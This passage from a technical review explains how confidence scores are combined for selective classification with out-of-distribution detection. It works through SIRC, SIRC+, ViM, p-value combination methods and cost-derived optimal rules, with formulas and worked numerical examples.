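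The rule itself is

C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

The first bracket, called the doubt below, is the distance between the primary score and its maximum. For MSP the doubt is 1 − MSP, and for negative entropy it is the entropy itself. The second bracket is always greater than 1 and grows as the secondary score falls. SIRC multiplies the doubt by this factor, and the minus sign turns the result back into a confidence score, with 0 as its highest possible value.

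The parameter a sets the level of the secondary score at which the factor reaches 2, and b sets how quickly the factor grows below that level. Xia and Bouganis place a three standard deviations below the ID mean and set b to 1 divided by the standard deviation, both of which they can compute without OOD data. If u is the number of standard deviations by which the secondary score lies above its ID mean, the factor becomes

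1 + exp(−(u + 3))

Xia and Bouganis's published code computes these parameters and ViM's in a single script, which needs to run only once per network.

Taking logarithms gives a second form with the same ranking:

−log(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) − log(1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

This form is safer to compute because the exponential in the original can exceed the largest number the computer can represent. It also shows that SIRC is a sum of two transformed scores rather than the raw ones.

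The four assumptions motivate this formula but do not require it. Other functions would also rely on the primary score when the secondary score is normal. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) call the existing techniques for SCOD heuristic and derive their own estimators from explicitly stated costs.

### The shape of the boundary

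Suppose the primary score is MSP and the system accepts an input when C ≥ −t. Solving for MSP gives the lowest value that the system accepts at each level of the secondary score:

MSP = 1 − t / (1 + exp(−(u + 3)))

This curve is a sigmoid, an S shape that is flat at both ends. At t = 0.21, an input with an average secondary score needs an MSP of 0.80 to be accepted. An input whose secondary score is far above the mean needs 0.79, and one that is a standard deviation below the mean needs 0.82. Over this range the boundary is almost vertical, and SIRC behaves much like MSP alone. As the secondary score falls further, the boundary bends to the right. The required MSP is 0.90 at three standard deviations below the mean, 0.99 at six, and 0.9998 at ten.

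The OOD input from the earlier example has an MSP of 0.99, so its doubt is 0.01. Its secondary score is six deviations below the mean, which gives a factor of 1 + e³, or 21.1. An input with an average secondary score has a factor of 1 + e⁻³, or 1.05. The ratio of the two factors is exactly e³, about 20. The OOD input therefore ranks the same as an input with an average secondary score and a doubt of 0.20, or an MSP of 0.80.

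The table compares SIRC with the weighted sum for inputs with an MSP of 0.99. Each entry is the MSP that an input with an average second score would need to rank equally with the given input. The two rules give the same result at six standard deviations below the mean because the sum's weight was chosen to make them match there.

| Secondary score, in standard deviations from the ID mean | Weighted sum | SIRC |
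|---|---|---|
| +1 | above every average input | 0.990 |
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| −1 | 0.958 | 0.989 |
| −2 | 0.926 | 0.987 |
| −3 | 0.895 | 0.981 |
| −4 | 0.863 | 0.965 |
| −6 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| −8 | 0.736 | below every average input |

Most ID inputs fall in the first four rows, which all have the same MSP. The weighted sum spreads these rows over a wide range of ranks, while SIRC keeps them close together. If two inputs have secondary scores between one standard deviation below the mean and two above it, SIRC can reverse their MSP order only when their doubts differ by less than 13%. For example, such an input with an MSP of 0.90 can rank below one with an MSP of 0.89, but not below one with 0.88.

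When the secondary score is far below a, the 1 in the factor hardly matters, and the log form becomes a weighted sum of the secondary score and the logarithm of the doubt. Each further drop of one standard deviation in the secondary score then multiplies the doubt by e, about 2.7. The same kind of fixed trade-off harms ViM, but it does less harm here because few ID inputs have such low secondary scores. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one ID input in 700 would lie more than three standard deviations below the mean.

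SIRC also limits the damage when a secondary score fails. If OOD inputs have ordinary or even high secondary scores, as with Residual on the nature photographs, their factors stay close to 1 and the ranking stays close to the softmax order. On those photographs, adding Residual to Energy in ViM raised the share of accepted OOD images by 25 percentage points, compared with about half a point when Residual was added to entropy through SIRC.

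SIRC still ranks some correctly classified ID inputs too low because their features are unusual. An input with an MSP of 0.99 and a secondary score four standard deviations below the mean ranks the same as an average input with an MSP of 0.965, whether or not the answer is right. For this reason, Xia and Bouganis expect SIRC to rank ordinary errors slightly worse than the primary score alone does. An operator can reduce this effect by lowering a and raising b, which moves the bend down and makes it steeper, but the secondary score then contributes less.

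### Very confident OOD inputs

SIRC multiplies 1 − MSP by a factor that depends on the secondary score, so when MSP is very close to 1, only an extremely low secondary score can change the ranking much. For example, a lead of 13.8 over a single rival logit is enough to give an OOD input an MSP of 1 − 10⁻⁶. To rank level with an average input (one whose secondary score is at the mean) of MSP 0.9, this input needs a factor of about 105,000, which requires a secondary score 14.6 standard deviations below the mean. At six deviations below, SIRC still ranks it level with an average input of MSP 0.99998. The weighted sum handles this input better, ranking it level with an average input of MSP 0.81, because it subtracts a fixed amount for each deviation and MSP cannot rise above 1 to offset the loss.

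For each tenfold reduction in doubt, the secondary score must fall by about another 2.3 deviations. Using entropy as the primary score slightly reduces the required fall, because entropy shrinks more slowly than 1 − MSP. With one rival class in both inputs, the required fall is 13.0 deviations instead of 14.6.

When the MSP is exactly 1, the doubt is zero, and so is its product with any factor. C is then at its maximum, so no secondary score can cause the system to reject the input. The softmax never reaches 1 in exact arithmetic, but with 32-bit numbers the MSP rounds to exactly 1 once the largest logit is about 17 above a single competing logit. The log form has the same problem, since −log 0 is infinite.

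Programmers can avoid the rounding by computing the logarithm of the doubt directly from the logits:

log(1 − MSP) = log Σ exp(vₖ) over the other classes − log Σ exp(vₖ) over all classes

A script in the PyTorch forum thread *How to calculate log(1 − softmax(X)) numerically stably* computes this logarithm by treating the largest logit separately. The calculation separates inputs that would otherwise tie at the top, but it doesn't solve the underlying problem. An input with a doubt of 10⁻¹² still needs a second score 28 standard deviations below the mean to rank level with an input that has an MSP of 0.9 and an average second score.

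*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a theoretical reason to expect such inputs. It covers networks built from ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If one multiplies an input by an ever larger number, such a network eventually acts on it as a single linear function plus a constant. The logits then change at different constant rates as the multiplier grows, so the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing and the MSP approaches 1. Under a mild condition on the weights, this happens for almost every starting input. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit, but Hein and colleagues note that the same idea can in principle produce very confident answers there too.

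Hein and colleagues conclude that a method that uses only the network's output cannot detect these inputs. SIRC also uses the features, but whether this helps depends on the secondary score. The feature norm grows with the multiplier, which makes the input look more trustworthy. KNN compares vectors of length 1, which are at most 2 apart, so its factor has an upper limit while the doubt keeps shrinking towards zero. The length of the residual does grow with the multiplier, so the logarithm of its factor rises at a steady rate. The logarithm of the doubt also falls at a steady rate, and SIRC with Residual eventually rejects the input only if the factor's logarithm rises faster than the doubt's logarithm falls.

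A separate threshold for each score avoids the problem. The accepted region on the plane is then the upper right-hand corner, so the system rejects any input whose secondary score is too low, even if its MSP is 1. Li and colleagues, whose joint metrics use two thresholds in this way, argue that a single number can hardly separate correct ID inputs from both other groups. However, a single number can produce the same region if it is the smaller of the two scores after rescaling. Either rule ignores how the scores combine, so it accepts an input that barely passes both tests, although two mediocre scores together may be good grounds for abstaining.

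An operator who wants to keep SIRC could also set a minimum for the doubt. With a minimum of 0.001, an input with an MSP of 1 would rank level with an input that has an MSP of 0.9 and an average secondary score if its own secondary score were 7.6 standard deviations below the mean. But all inputs with an MSP above 0.999 would have the same doubt, so only the secondary score would determine their order.

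Other remedies change the network. Hein and colleagues train it to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes on noise images and slightly altered versions of them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the training data. The extra class resembles ViM's virtual class but is part of the classifier itself.

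### SIRC+ for several secondary scores

No secondary score detects every kind of OOD input. On frames from colonoscopy videos, for example, Residual fails but KNN still helps. Xia and Bouganis therefore extend SIRC to several secondary scores, S₂ to S_M, with one factor for each:

C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) · Πₘ (1 + exp(−bₘ(Sₘ − aₘ)))

They call this version SIRC+. In the log form, the factors become separate terms in a sum:

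−log(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) − Σₘ log(1 + exp(−bₘ(Sₘ − aₘ)))

Each secondary score has its own a and b, calculated from that score's ID mean and standard deviation as before. The operator does not have to choose relative weights for the scores.

One very low secondary score is enough to move an input down the ranking. Suppose KNN is six standard deviations below its mean while Residual and the feature norm are average. The two average scores each contribute a factor of 1.05, as they would for an average input, so the low KNN score alone raises the doubt twentyfold. High scores cannot cancel this increase because no factor can fall below 1. Even an extremely high Residual would reduce the doubt by less than 5%. In a sum of standardised scores, by contrast, a Residual six standard deviations above its mean would cancel the low KNN score.

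The effects of two low scores multiply. If both KNN and Residual are six deviations below their means, the doubt of the input with MSP 0.99 rises by a factor of e⁶, or 403, to 4.03. This input then ranks below every average input, because no average input can have a doubt above 1. If one score is a more moderate 4.5 deviations below its mean, the input ranks level with an average input of MSP 0.95. If both scores are that low, it ranks level with an average input of MSP 0.73.

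OOD inputs on which the model is very confident are also easier to reject when several secondary scores are low. The table shows how many standard deviations below the mean these scores must be, if all are equally low, for an input to rank the same as one with an MSP of 0.9 and average secondary scores.

| MSP of the input | One secondary score | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
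| 0.999 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.9999 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.999999 | 14.6 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| exactly 1 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Multiplying the factors makes sense if each score contributes separate evidence. If two scores measure nearly the same thing, SIRC+ counts the same evidence twice. In the extreme case, an operator might include one score under two names. A correct ID input with an MSP of 0.99 and a score four standard deviations below the mean would then rank level with an input that has an average score and an MSP of 0.87. If the score were included only once, the second input's MSP would have to be 0.965 for the two to rank level. Mahalanobis and Residual, which depend on similar directions, come fairly close to this case.

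Xia and Bouganis checked whether the KNN score adds information beyond the Residual score. They grouped inputs by Residual score and, within each group, compared the KNN scores of ID images with those of OOD photographs from OpenImage-O. The OOD photographs still had lower KNN scores, so KNN does add information on this data set. The two scores are not necessarily independent, though, and SIRC+ has no term that corrects for their overlap.

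Yang and colleagues see such overlap as a general weakness of combined feature scores. They point to ComboOOD, which adds the Mahalanobis and KNN scores, and NNGuide, which multiplies Energy by a measure of similarity to the nearest neighbours. Both parts of each rule come from the same full feature vector and can fail together. In high-dimensional spaces, for example, a few training points may become the nearest neighbours of very many inputs, which makes OOD inputs appear closer to the training data than they are.

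Their own rule instead splits the feature vector into one part along the weights of the predicted class and a second part at right angles to it. They score the second part by how well its direction agrees with the average direction for that class, then combine this score with Energy, which they regard as a measure of the first part. The two scores were still weakly correlated (0.30 to 0.40). Scores computed from parts at right angles can be statistically dependent, and Energy also depends on the weights of all the other classes, which need not be at right angles to the second part.

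Adding secondary scores also disturbs the softmax order on ordinary ID inputs, because each factor varies a little even when nothing is unusual about the input. If a secondary score follows a normal distribution on ID inputs, its factor typically varies by about 8%. With three independent scores, the product varies by about 14%, and with three copies of the same score it varies by about 25%. Xia and Bouganis expected the resulting small losses in performance to add up and observed a slight effect. On ResNet-50, entropy alone ranked correct above wrong ID inputs with an AUROC of 90.07. SIRC with one secondary score gave between 90.00 and 90.13, and SIRC+ with all three gave 89.97. The share of wrong ID answers accepted at the threshold that keeps 95% of correct ones rose from 54.1% with entropy alone to 55.0% with SIRC+. Both changes are smaller than the variation between training runs, and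 Xia and Bouganis consider them acceptable in exchange for better detection of OOD inputs.

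## Putting scores on a common scale before combining them

A combination rule must set how much of one score offsets a given amount of another, and the raw values are a poor guide because their ranges differ. MSP lies between 0 and 1, the KNN score lies between −2 and 0, and RLog has no upper limit. Reehorst and Schniter (2025) point out in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* that in a simple sum, larger scores can overwhelm smaller ones even when the smaller ones are more informative.

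### Why scale matters only in a combination

A strictly increasing adjustment to a single score keeps the inputs in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot point out that calibrating a score this way therefore does not make a selective classifier better at choosing when to answer.

Two scores that rank inputs identically can produce different rankings when each is combined with the same secondary score. With only two classes, MSP is a strictly increasing function of RLog, the gap between the two logits, so both rank inputs in the same order. Suppose one input has an RLog of 6 and a secondary score one standard deviation below the mean, while another has an RLog of 3 and an average secondary score. Their MSPs are 0.998 and 0.953. If a rule adds 0.1 times the standardized secondary score to MSP, the totals are 0.898 and 0.953, so the second input ranks higher. If the rule adds the same amounts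 to RLog instead, the totals are 5.9 and 3.0, so the first input ranks higher.

A different weight on the secondary score can fix this pair but not every pair. MSP rises by 0.231 when RLog rises from 0 to 1, but by only 0.006 when RLog rises from 4.6 to 5.6, so no single weight can match both steps.

Methods that merge nearby scores are even riskier. Histogram binning gives all scores within an interval the same value. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for selective classification because the system can only choose at random among the inputs in a bin. In a combination, the secondary score would break these ties. If every MSP between 0.9 and 1 became 0.95, a score such as Residual would determine the order of the most confident inputs, even though it separates right from wrong answers no better than chance on ResNet-50.

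A proof by Heng and Soh also depends on the scale of the scores. They call a score optimal if it is an increasing function of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an input is if the classifier is right than if it is wrong. They argue that a weighted sum of two optimal scores corresponds to a product of likelihood ratios. The proof replaces each score with the logarithm of its ratio, because this doesn't change how that score ranks inputs. But it can change how the sum ranks them, as the example with MSP and RLog shows. The result therefore holds for sums of log likelihood ratios, but not for every sum of two optimal scores.

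### How SIRC sets a and b

SIRC multiplies the doubt (the primary score's distance from its maximum) by 1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)). With μ and σ for the secondary score's ID mean and standard deviation, the settings that Xia and Bouganis use are:

a = μ − 3σ

b = 1/σ

If Residual has a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 2, its a is −18 and its b is 0.5. If the feature norm has a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of 100, its a is 600 and its b is 0.01. A Residual of −20 and a feature norm of 500 are both four standard deviations below their means, and both give a factor of 3.7.

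This recipe makes the secondary score's unit and zero point irrelevant. To prove it, replace S₂ with S′ = rS₂ + d, where r is any positive number and d is any constant. The new mean is rμ + d and the new standard deviation is rσ. The recipe then gives

a′ = (rμ + d) − 3rσ = ra + d

b′ = 1/(rσ) = b/r

and therefore

b′(S′ − a′) = (b/r)(rS₂ + d − ra − d) = b(S₂ − a)

Every input keeps the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In SIRC+, the argument applies to each factor in turn. It requires the operator to recalculate a and b after the change, and r to be positive. Entering a distance instead of a negative distance would penalise the most familiar inputs.

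The primary score has the same property, because multiplying it by r multiplies every doubt by r. The simpler rules are less robust. In a weighted sum, adding a constant to the secondary score doesn't change the ranking, but multiplying the score does, unless the operator also adjusts the weight. In a product, multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change the ranking, but adding a constant can, as shown earlier.

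The proof does not extend to other increasing functions, such as the logarithm. Suppose the logarithm of the KNN distance is normally distributed on ID inputs, with mean log 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. The distance itself then has mean 0.523 and standard deviation 0.160. The table compares a distant input (MSP 0.98, distance 1.2) with a typical one (MSP 0.94, distance 0.5). An input with a larger product of doubt and factor ranks lower.

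| Secondary score | Distant input: deviations below the mean | Distant input: factor | Distant input: doubt × factor | Typical input: doubt × factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative distance | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0.088 | 0.063 |
| Negative log distance | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.038 | 0.063 |

SIRC ranks the distant input below the typical one when it uses the negative distance, but above it when it uses the negative log distance. The two versions of the KNN score give the same ranking when used alone.

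Heng and Soh use log distances in their scores because of how density is estimated from nearest neighbours. The standard estimate of the training data's density at a point is proportional to 1 divided by the distance raised to the number of dimensions, so its logarithm is a constant minus a multiple of the log distance. This is a reason to use log distances in rules that add log likelihoods, but SIRC is not derived from such a rule.

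### Weak points of the three-deviation recipe

In SIRC+, the parameter a lies three standard deviations below the mean of each secondary score, but the share of ID inputs that fall below a depends on the score's distribution. The share is 0.13% for a normal distribution, but many scores are skewed. It is 1.0% for the negative KNN distances in the example, and would be 1.8% if the distances followed an exponential distribution. The maximum for any distribution is 10%. A score with a long lower tail therefore lowers the rank of more ordinary inputs than the other scores do.

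The penalty to each input is usually modest. At a, the factor is 2, so an input with an MSP of 0.99 ranks the same as an average input with an MSP of 0.981. Inputs further out in a long tail receive a larger penalty.

A short lower tail causes the opposite problem. The feature norm cannot fall below zero, so if its standard deviation is half its mean, it can be at most two standard deviations below the mean, and the factor can never exceed 1.37. SIRC would then make little use of the feature norm, even for OOD inputs that barely activate the network.

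An operator could instead set a at a percentile, such as the score that 0.1% of held-out ID inputs fall below. Estimating this percentile takes thousands of inputs, far more than estimating the mean and standard deviation. If a is set from the mean and standard deviation of a normally distributed score, its standard error is about a third of a standard deviation with 50 inputs and about 0.03 standard deviations with 5,000. Liang and colleagues would use these amounts of data to fit such scores for 10 and 1,000 classes, respectively. Xia and Bouganis also let operators tune a and b in other ways, including on synthetic OOD images.

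The choice of ID data matters too. Xia and Bouganis allow either training or validation data. In their experiments they used the whole ImageNet-200 training set, and a random 250,000 training images for networks with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. But a network has adapted to its training images, so their features may be less varied than those of new ID images. Suppose that new ID images have a mean score half a training standard deviation lower and a standard deviation 1.2 times as large. If the scores are normally distributed, 1.9% of the new images would fall below a instead of 0.13%, an error that using held-out images avoids.

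KNN has a further problem with training data, because a training image that is among the stored examples is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. Its tenth neighbour is therefore the ninth other image. If the features vary locally in about ten independent directions, this shortens the distance by only about 1%, but with k = 2, the value that worked best for Liang and colleagues, it shortens it by about 7%. With k = 1, the distance would be zero for every stored image.

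Xia and Bouganis use a k of 10 and store few of the training images, so self-matches should have little effect on their mean and standard deviation. The instructions published with their code do not mention self-matches, so anyone who reuses the code with a small k should check how it handles them, or calculate the statistics on held-out images.

### Choosing the weight in a sum

ViM sets its weight α to the average largest logit divided by the average length of the residual, so the weighted length has the same average as the largest logit. If the average largest logit is 15 and the average length is 10, α is 1.5. Changing the residual's units doesn't affect the result, because α changes to compensate.

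However, α depends on the zero point of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit raises every input's Energy by 10, which doesn't change their ranking by Energy. But it also raises α from 1.5 to 2.5, which gives the residual two thirds more weight.

Two scores with the same average can still have unequal influence on the combined ranking, because only differences between inputs affect the ranking. If α is 1.5 and the residual length has a standard deviation of 0.5, it typically shifts an input's combined score by 0.75 points on the Energy scale. If the standard deviation is 4, the typical shift is 6 points, even though the average and α are the same.

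CSI (contrastive shifted instances), an OOD detector that combines 12 scores, uses a similar rule, dividing parts of its sum by averages over the training data. Reehorst and Schniter call this rule heuristic and note that it gives no clear way to include further scores. Dividing by an average also fails if the average is close to zero.

Heng and Soh combine two scores as s₁ + λs₂. They suggest choosing λ on a validation set or, more simply, balancing the magnitudes of the two scores so that neither overpowers the other. If magnitude means standard deviation, then λ = σ₁/σ₂, and the ranking is the same as for

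s₁/σ₁ + s₂/σ₂

When the scores are weighted to balance their standard deviations, shifting either score or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the ranking. Balancing their averages instead would work poorly for some scores. For example, Δ-KNN compares the log distances to wrongly and correctly classified training examples. It is positive for inputs closer to the correct examples and negative for the others, so its average may be near zero. If RLog has a standard deviation of 3 and Δ-KNN has one of 0.1, balancing the standard deviations gives Δ-KNN a weight of 30.

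Balancing the scores' influence is mainly a reasonable starting point when there are no labelled errors for fitting the weight. It is not necessarily the best choice. Shin and Kim, for example, chose weights for CANARY that heavily favour MSP.

### Temperature and the scale of the logits

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax:

πᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(vₖ/T)

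A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. Practitioners usually choose T on labelled held-out data so that the probabilities match the observed accuracy.

With more than two classes, temperature can change the order of MSP, just as multiplying the logits by four did in the earlier example. Liang and colleagues trace this to the gaps between the largest logit and the others:

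MSP = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−gapⱼ/T))

At a low temperature, the smallest gap dominates the sum, so MSP ranks inputs almost the same way RLog does. At a very high temperature, all gaps count about equally, and MSP ranks inputs by how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit. Liang and colleagues see no natural choice between these extremes. They warn that a researcher could make a softmax score look better or worse just by rescaling the logits.

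Calibrating a single score may have little effect on how well it ranks predictions. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling on three networks for CIFAR-100. It improved calibration on all three but hardly reduced the gap to a perfect ranking.

Temperature can change the ranking by a combined score even when it leaves the ranking by MSP unchanged. Suppose an OOD input has an MSP of 0.9999, an ID input has an MSP of 0.90 and an average secondary score, and each has only one competing class. At T = 1, SIRC scores them equally if the OOD input's secondary score is 10.0 standard deviations below the mean. At T = 2, their MSPs become 0.990 and 0.75, and 6.2 standard deviations are enough. A higher temperature therefore makes OOD inputs with high MSP easier to reject.

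Raising T also makes SIRC follow the softmax order less closely on ordinary inputs. At T = 1, ordinary secondary scores can reverse the order of two inputs only if their doubts differ by less than 13%. At T = 2, for confident inputs with one rival class, that limit rises to about 28%, measured on the T = 1 doubts. Choosing T therefore partly sets how much weight the secondary score gets.

Doubling all logits doubles every RLog value. This doesn't change the ranking when RLog is used alone, but it halves the relative influence of any distance added to it. Setting λ from the standard deviations of the two scores, instead of using a fixed value, corrects for this.

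The scale of the logits may explain why SIRC ranked predictions poorly on a version of CLIP, a vision-language model. Heng and Soh tested it there with MSP and the feature norm as its two scores and the usual a and b. On ImageNet, the normalised AURC was 0.54 for MSP and 1.04 for SIRC, which is slightly worse than a random ranking. SIRC should stay close to MSP when the secondary score is uninformative, and it did on the image classifier EVA, where the normalised AURC was 0.29 for SIRC and 0.26 for MSP.

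CLIP compares an image with the text of each label using cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. If the softmax uses these values directly, the MSP for 1,000 classes cannot exceed 0.0073, so every doubt lies between 0.992 and 0.999. Lowering the feature norm from the mean to one standard deviation below it raises the factor by 8%, a larger change than the full range of MSP can produce. SIRC would then rank inputs almost entirely by the feature norm. MSP and the largest logit also had the same normalised AURC (0.542), which fits this explanation because the two scores behave similarly when the logits are small. Before using SIRC, an operator should check that doubts vary much more than the factors do between ordinary inputs.

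### Converting scores to p-values

A p-value replaces a score with its rank among reference inputs. To calculate it, count how many held-out reference inputs score no higher than the new input:

p = (1 + number scoring no higher) / (1 + number of reference inputs)

If 29 of 999 reference inputs have KNN scores no higher than the new input's, the new input's p-value is (29 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.03. Adding 1 prevents a p-value of zero, whose logarithm would be infinite. A strictly increasing change to a score doesn't alter its p-values, so KNN distances and log distances give the same p-values. Skewness doesn't matter either, because a p-value of 0.01 is equally rare for every score.

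Reehorst and Schniter use p-values for OOD detection, with ID inputs as the reference. For selective classification, correctly classified ID inputs are a better reference, because rejecting inputs with a p-value of 0.05 or less then discards about 5% of the correct answers. CANARY uses this reference, and its sum of log percentiles is a weighted form of Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values.

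The table shows four ways to combine the p-values for MSP and KNN. Each column heading lists the MSP p-value first, then the KNN p-value. The results are also p-values, but the Fisher and Stouffer results assume that the two scores are independent on reference inputs.

| Method | Calculation for two p-values | 0.04 and 0.03 | 0.50 and 0.004 | 0.99 and 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | P(1 − ln P), where P is their product | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
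| Stouffer | Convert both to points on a standard normal curve, add them, divide by √2 and convert back | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.41 |
| Bonferroni | Twice the smaller one | 0.060 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Simes | Twice the smaller one or the larger one, whichever is lower | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

With a limit of 1%, Fisher's method rejects only the input with two fairly low scores, while Bonferroni and Simes reject only the two inputs with a very low KNN score. The last column represents an OOD input on which the network is very confident. Stouffer's method accepts it even with a limit of 5%, because the high MSP cancels most of the low KNN score. The other three methods reject it at that limit and would do so even if its MSP were exactly 1, in which case SIRC could never reject it.

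Scores from the same network are rarely independent. If an operator entered the same score twice, Fisher's method with a nominal limit of 5% would reject 9.3% of the reference population. Bonferroni's limit holds under any dependence, but with two identical scores it rejects only 2.5%. Simes rejects exactly 5% in this case. Its limit also holds for independent scores and many positively related ones, but not for every kind of dependence.

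Reehorst and Schniter also model their scores as independent, although they do not expect this to be true. To control the false-alarm rate without this assumption, they calculate the combined score on a separate set of held-out ID inputs and use each new score's rank among these to compute a new p-value. This gives the correct rate even if the scores are dependent, provided that new ID inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Dependence can still make the ranking worse, as it can in SIRC+.

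Other OOD detectors apply these methods inside the network. According to Reehorst and Schniter, Haroush and colleagues (2022) calculated p-values for each class, layer and channel and combined them with the Fisher and Simes methods. Magesh and colleagues (2022) used the Benjamini-Hochberg multiple-testing procedure, which here has the same test statistic as the Simes method, and obtained a guarantee on the false-alarm rate.

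Reehorst and Schniter compared the methods on 24 scores from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. With four other image sets as OOD data and a false-alarm rate of 5%, Stouffer detected 86.3% of OOD inputs on average, Fisher 86.2%, Simes 80.1% and Bonferroni 79.2%. When the OOD inputs came from a CIFAR-10 class left out of training, the four methods performed almost equally, detecting between 73% and 75% at a false-alarm rate of 25%.

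Their own rule did about as well as the best of these in the first test and slightly better in the second, with 75.2%. It converts each p-value to a point z on the standard normal curve and adds up

−z²/2 if z ≤ −0.25

0.25z + 0.03 if z > −0.25

Like SIRC, this rule reacts strongly to unusually low scores and only weakly to differences among normal ones. But it treats all scores alike, whereas SIRC gives priority to a primary score.

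A common scale does not show which scores are useful. In the test with the left-out class, Reehorst and Schniter's rule had an AUROC of 0.845 with four scores of the best type, but 0.824 with all 24. Most of the additional scores were much weaker, but the rule gave them the same influence as the better ones.

The experiments measured only OOD detection. In selective classification, Fisher's method, like a weighted sum, has the drawback of reacting to differences between ordinary secondary scores. For example, it ranks an ID input with a KNN p-value of 0.8 level with one whose KNN p-value is 0.2 and whose MSP p-value is four times as high. Unequal weights reduce this effect. With 95% of the weight on MSP, the same difference in KNN offsets only an 8% difference in the MSP p-value, but a very low KNN score then does much less to get an OOD input rejected.

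## What the optimal rule looks like

SIRC, ViM and the p-value methods each start from a convenient formula for combining scores. One can instead start from the costs of the mistakes and work out which inputs a system should accept. Two groups did this at about the same time: Narasimhan and colleagues, and Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*. Both found that the best SCOD rule adds two quantities. One is e(x), the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong if x is an ID input. The other is the density ratio, which measures how much more common inputs like x are among OOD inputs than among ID inputs:

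R(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

If the softmax is calibrated, e(x) is 1 − MSP, the same quantity as the doubt in SIRC. Secondary scores such as KNN and Residual are rough substitutes for R(x).

### A fixed share of accepted ID inputs

Suppose the system must accept a share c of all ID inputs. As before, α is the share of incoming inputs that are ID, an accepted error on an ID input costs β, and an accepted OOD input costs 1 − β. With g(x) = 1 for accepted inputs and 0 for the rest, the average cost per incoming input is

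αβ · E_ID[e(x) g(x)] + (1 − α)(1 − β) · E_OOD[g(x)]

Multiplying by R(x) turns an average over OOD inputs into an average over ID inputs, so the cost equals

E_ID[ g(x) · (αβ e(x) + (1 − α)(1 − β) R(x)) ]

Every accepted ID input counts equally towards c, but each adds a different cost, given by the inner bracket. The cheapest way to reach c is to accept inputs in order of this cost, lowest first. Dividing by αβ gives the rule:

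accept x if e(x) + w · R(x) ≤ λ, where w = (1 − α)(1 − β) / (αβ)

The threshold λ is the value at which the system accepts a fraction c of ID inputs. Written as a confidence score, the rule is −e(x) − w · R(x), which is equivalent to MSP − w · R(x) for a calibrated network. Inputs that never occur in distribution have an infinite R(x), so the system always rejects them.

With β = 0.5, w is 0.01 if 1% of inputs are OOD, 0.11 if 10% are, and 1 if half are. Lowering β to 0.1 makes an OOD answer count nine times as much as an ordinary error and multiplies each of these weights by nine. The operator can choose β but usually knows little about α, and when OOD inputs are rare, a relative error in α produces nearly the same relative error in w.

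Franc and colleagues obtain the same sum from three formulations of the problem. In the first, the operator sets a penalty for each mistake and each abstention. In the other two, the operator minimises the error rate on accepted ID inputs while accepting at least a given share of ID inputs. One of these also limits the share of OOD inputs accepted, and the other limits the share of accepted inputs that are OOD. Only the first formulation gives an explicit formula for w. In the other two, w depends on the two distributions and the operator has to search for it. In a synthetic example that required accepting at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs, the sum with the best weight had an error rate of 13.3% on accepted ID inputs. Ranking by R(x) alone gave 15.7%, and ranking by e(x) alone could not meet both requirements.

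### Counting coverage over all inputs

The derivation minimises total cost, whereas the selective risk of Xia and Bouganis divides that cost by the number of accepted inputs, including OOD ones. With c fixed, this division changes the factor 1 − β in the weight to 1 − β minus the lowest achievable risk, which can make the weight negative. For example, if β is 0.9 and the lowest achievable risk is 0.15, each accepted OOD input adds only 0.1 to the total cost. This is less than the average of 0.15, so accepting more of them lowers the average.

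Fixing the share of all inputs that the system answers removes this problem, because the number of accepted inputs is then constant. It also changes the ranking. An accepted OOD input now uses up some of the coverage, so the best rule accepts inputs in order of their expected cost per answer:

β · P(ID | x) · e(x) + (1 − β) · P(OOD | x)

Here P(OOD | x) is the probability that an input like x is OOD, which follows from α and the density ratio:

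P(OOD | x) = (1 − α) R(x) / (α + (1 − α) R(x))

With α = β = 0.5, the ranking of two kinds of input can depend on how coverage is defined. Kind A has e = 0.5 and R = 0, and kind B has e = 0 and R = 0.6. When the ID share is fixed, A ranks higher because its e + wR is lower (0.5 against 0.6). Accepting 100 ID inputs of kind A produces 50 errors, while accepting 100 of kind B also lets in 60 OOD inputs, which are all errors. When coverage includes all inputs, those 60 also count as answers, so B ranks higher because 60 of its 160 answers are wrong (37.5%), against 50 of 100 for A.

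Narasimhan and colleagues study this version, in which the operator has a budget for abstentions. In the notation used here, their rule is to accept if

αβ e(x) + (1 − α)(1 − β − λ) R(x) ≤ αλ

where λ is the highest expected cost per answer that the system accepts. For any given λ this is still a weighted sum, but the weight on R(x) shrinks as λ rises. Changing the abstention budget therefore means changing the weight as well as the threshold. Anyone who implements the rule should take the constants from the paper's derivation, because its appendix on hyperparameters prints two of the formulas (those for c_in and c_out) the wrong way round.

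### Estimating the two quantities

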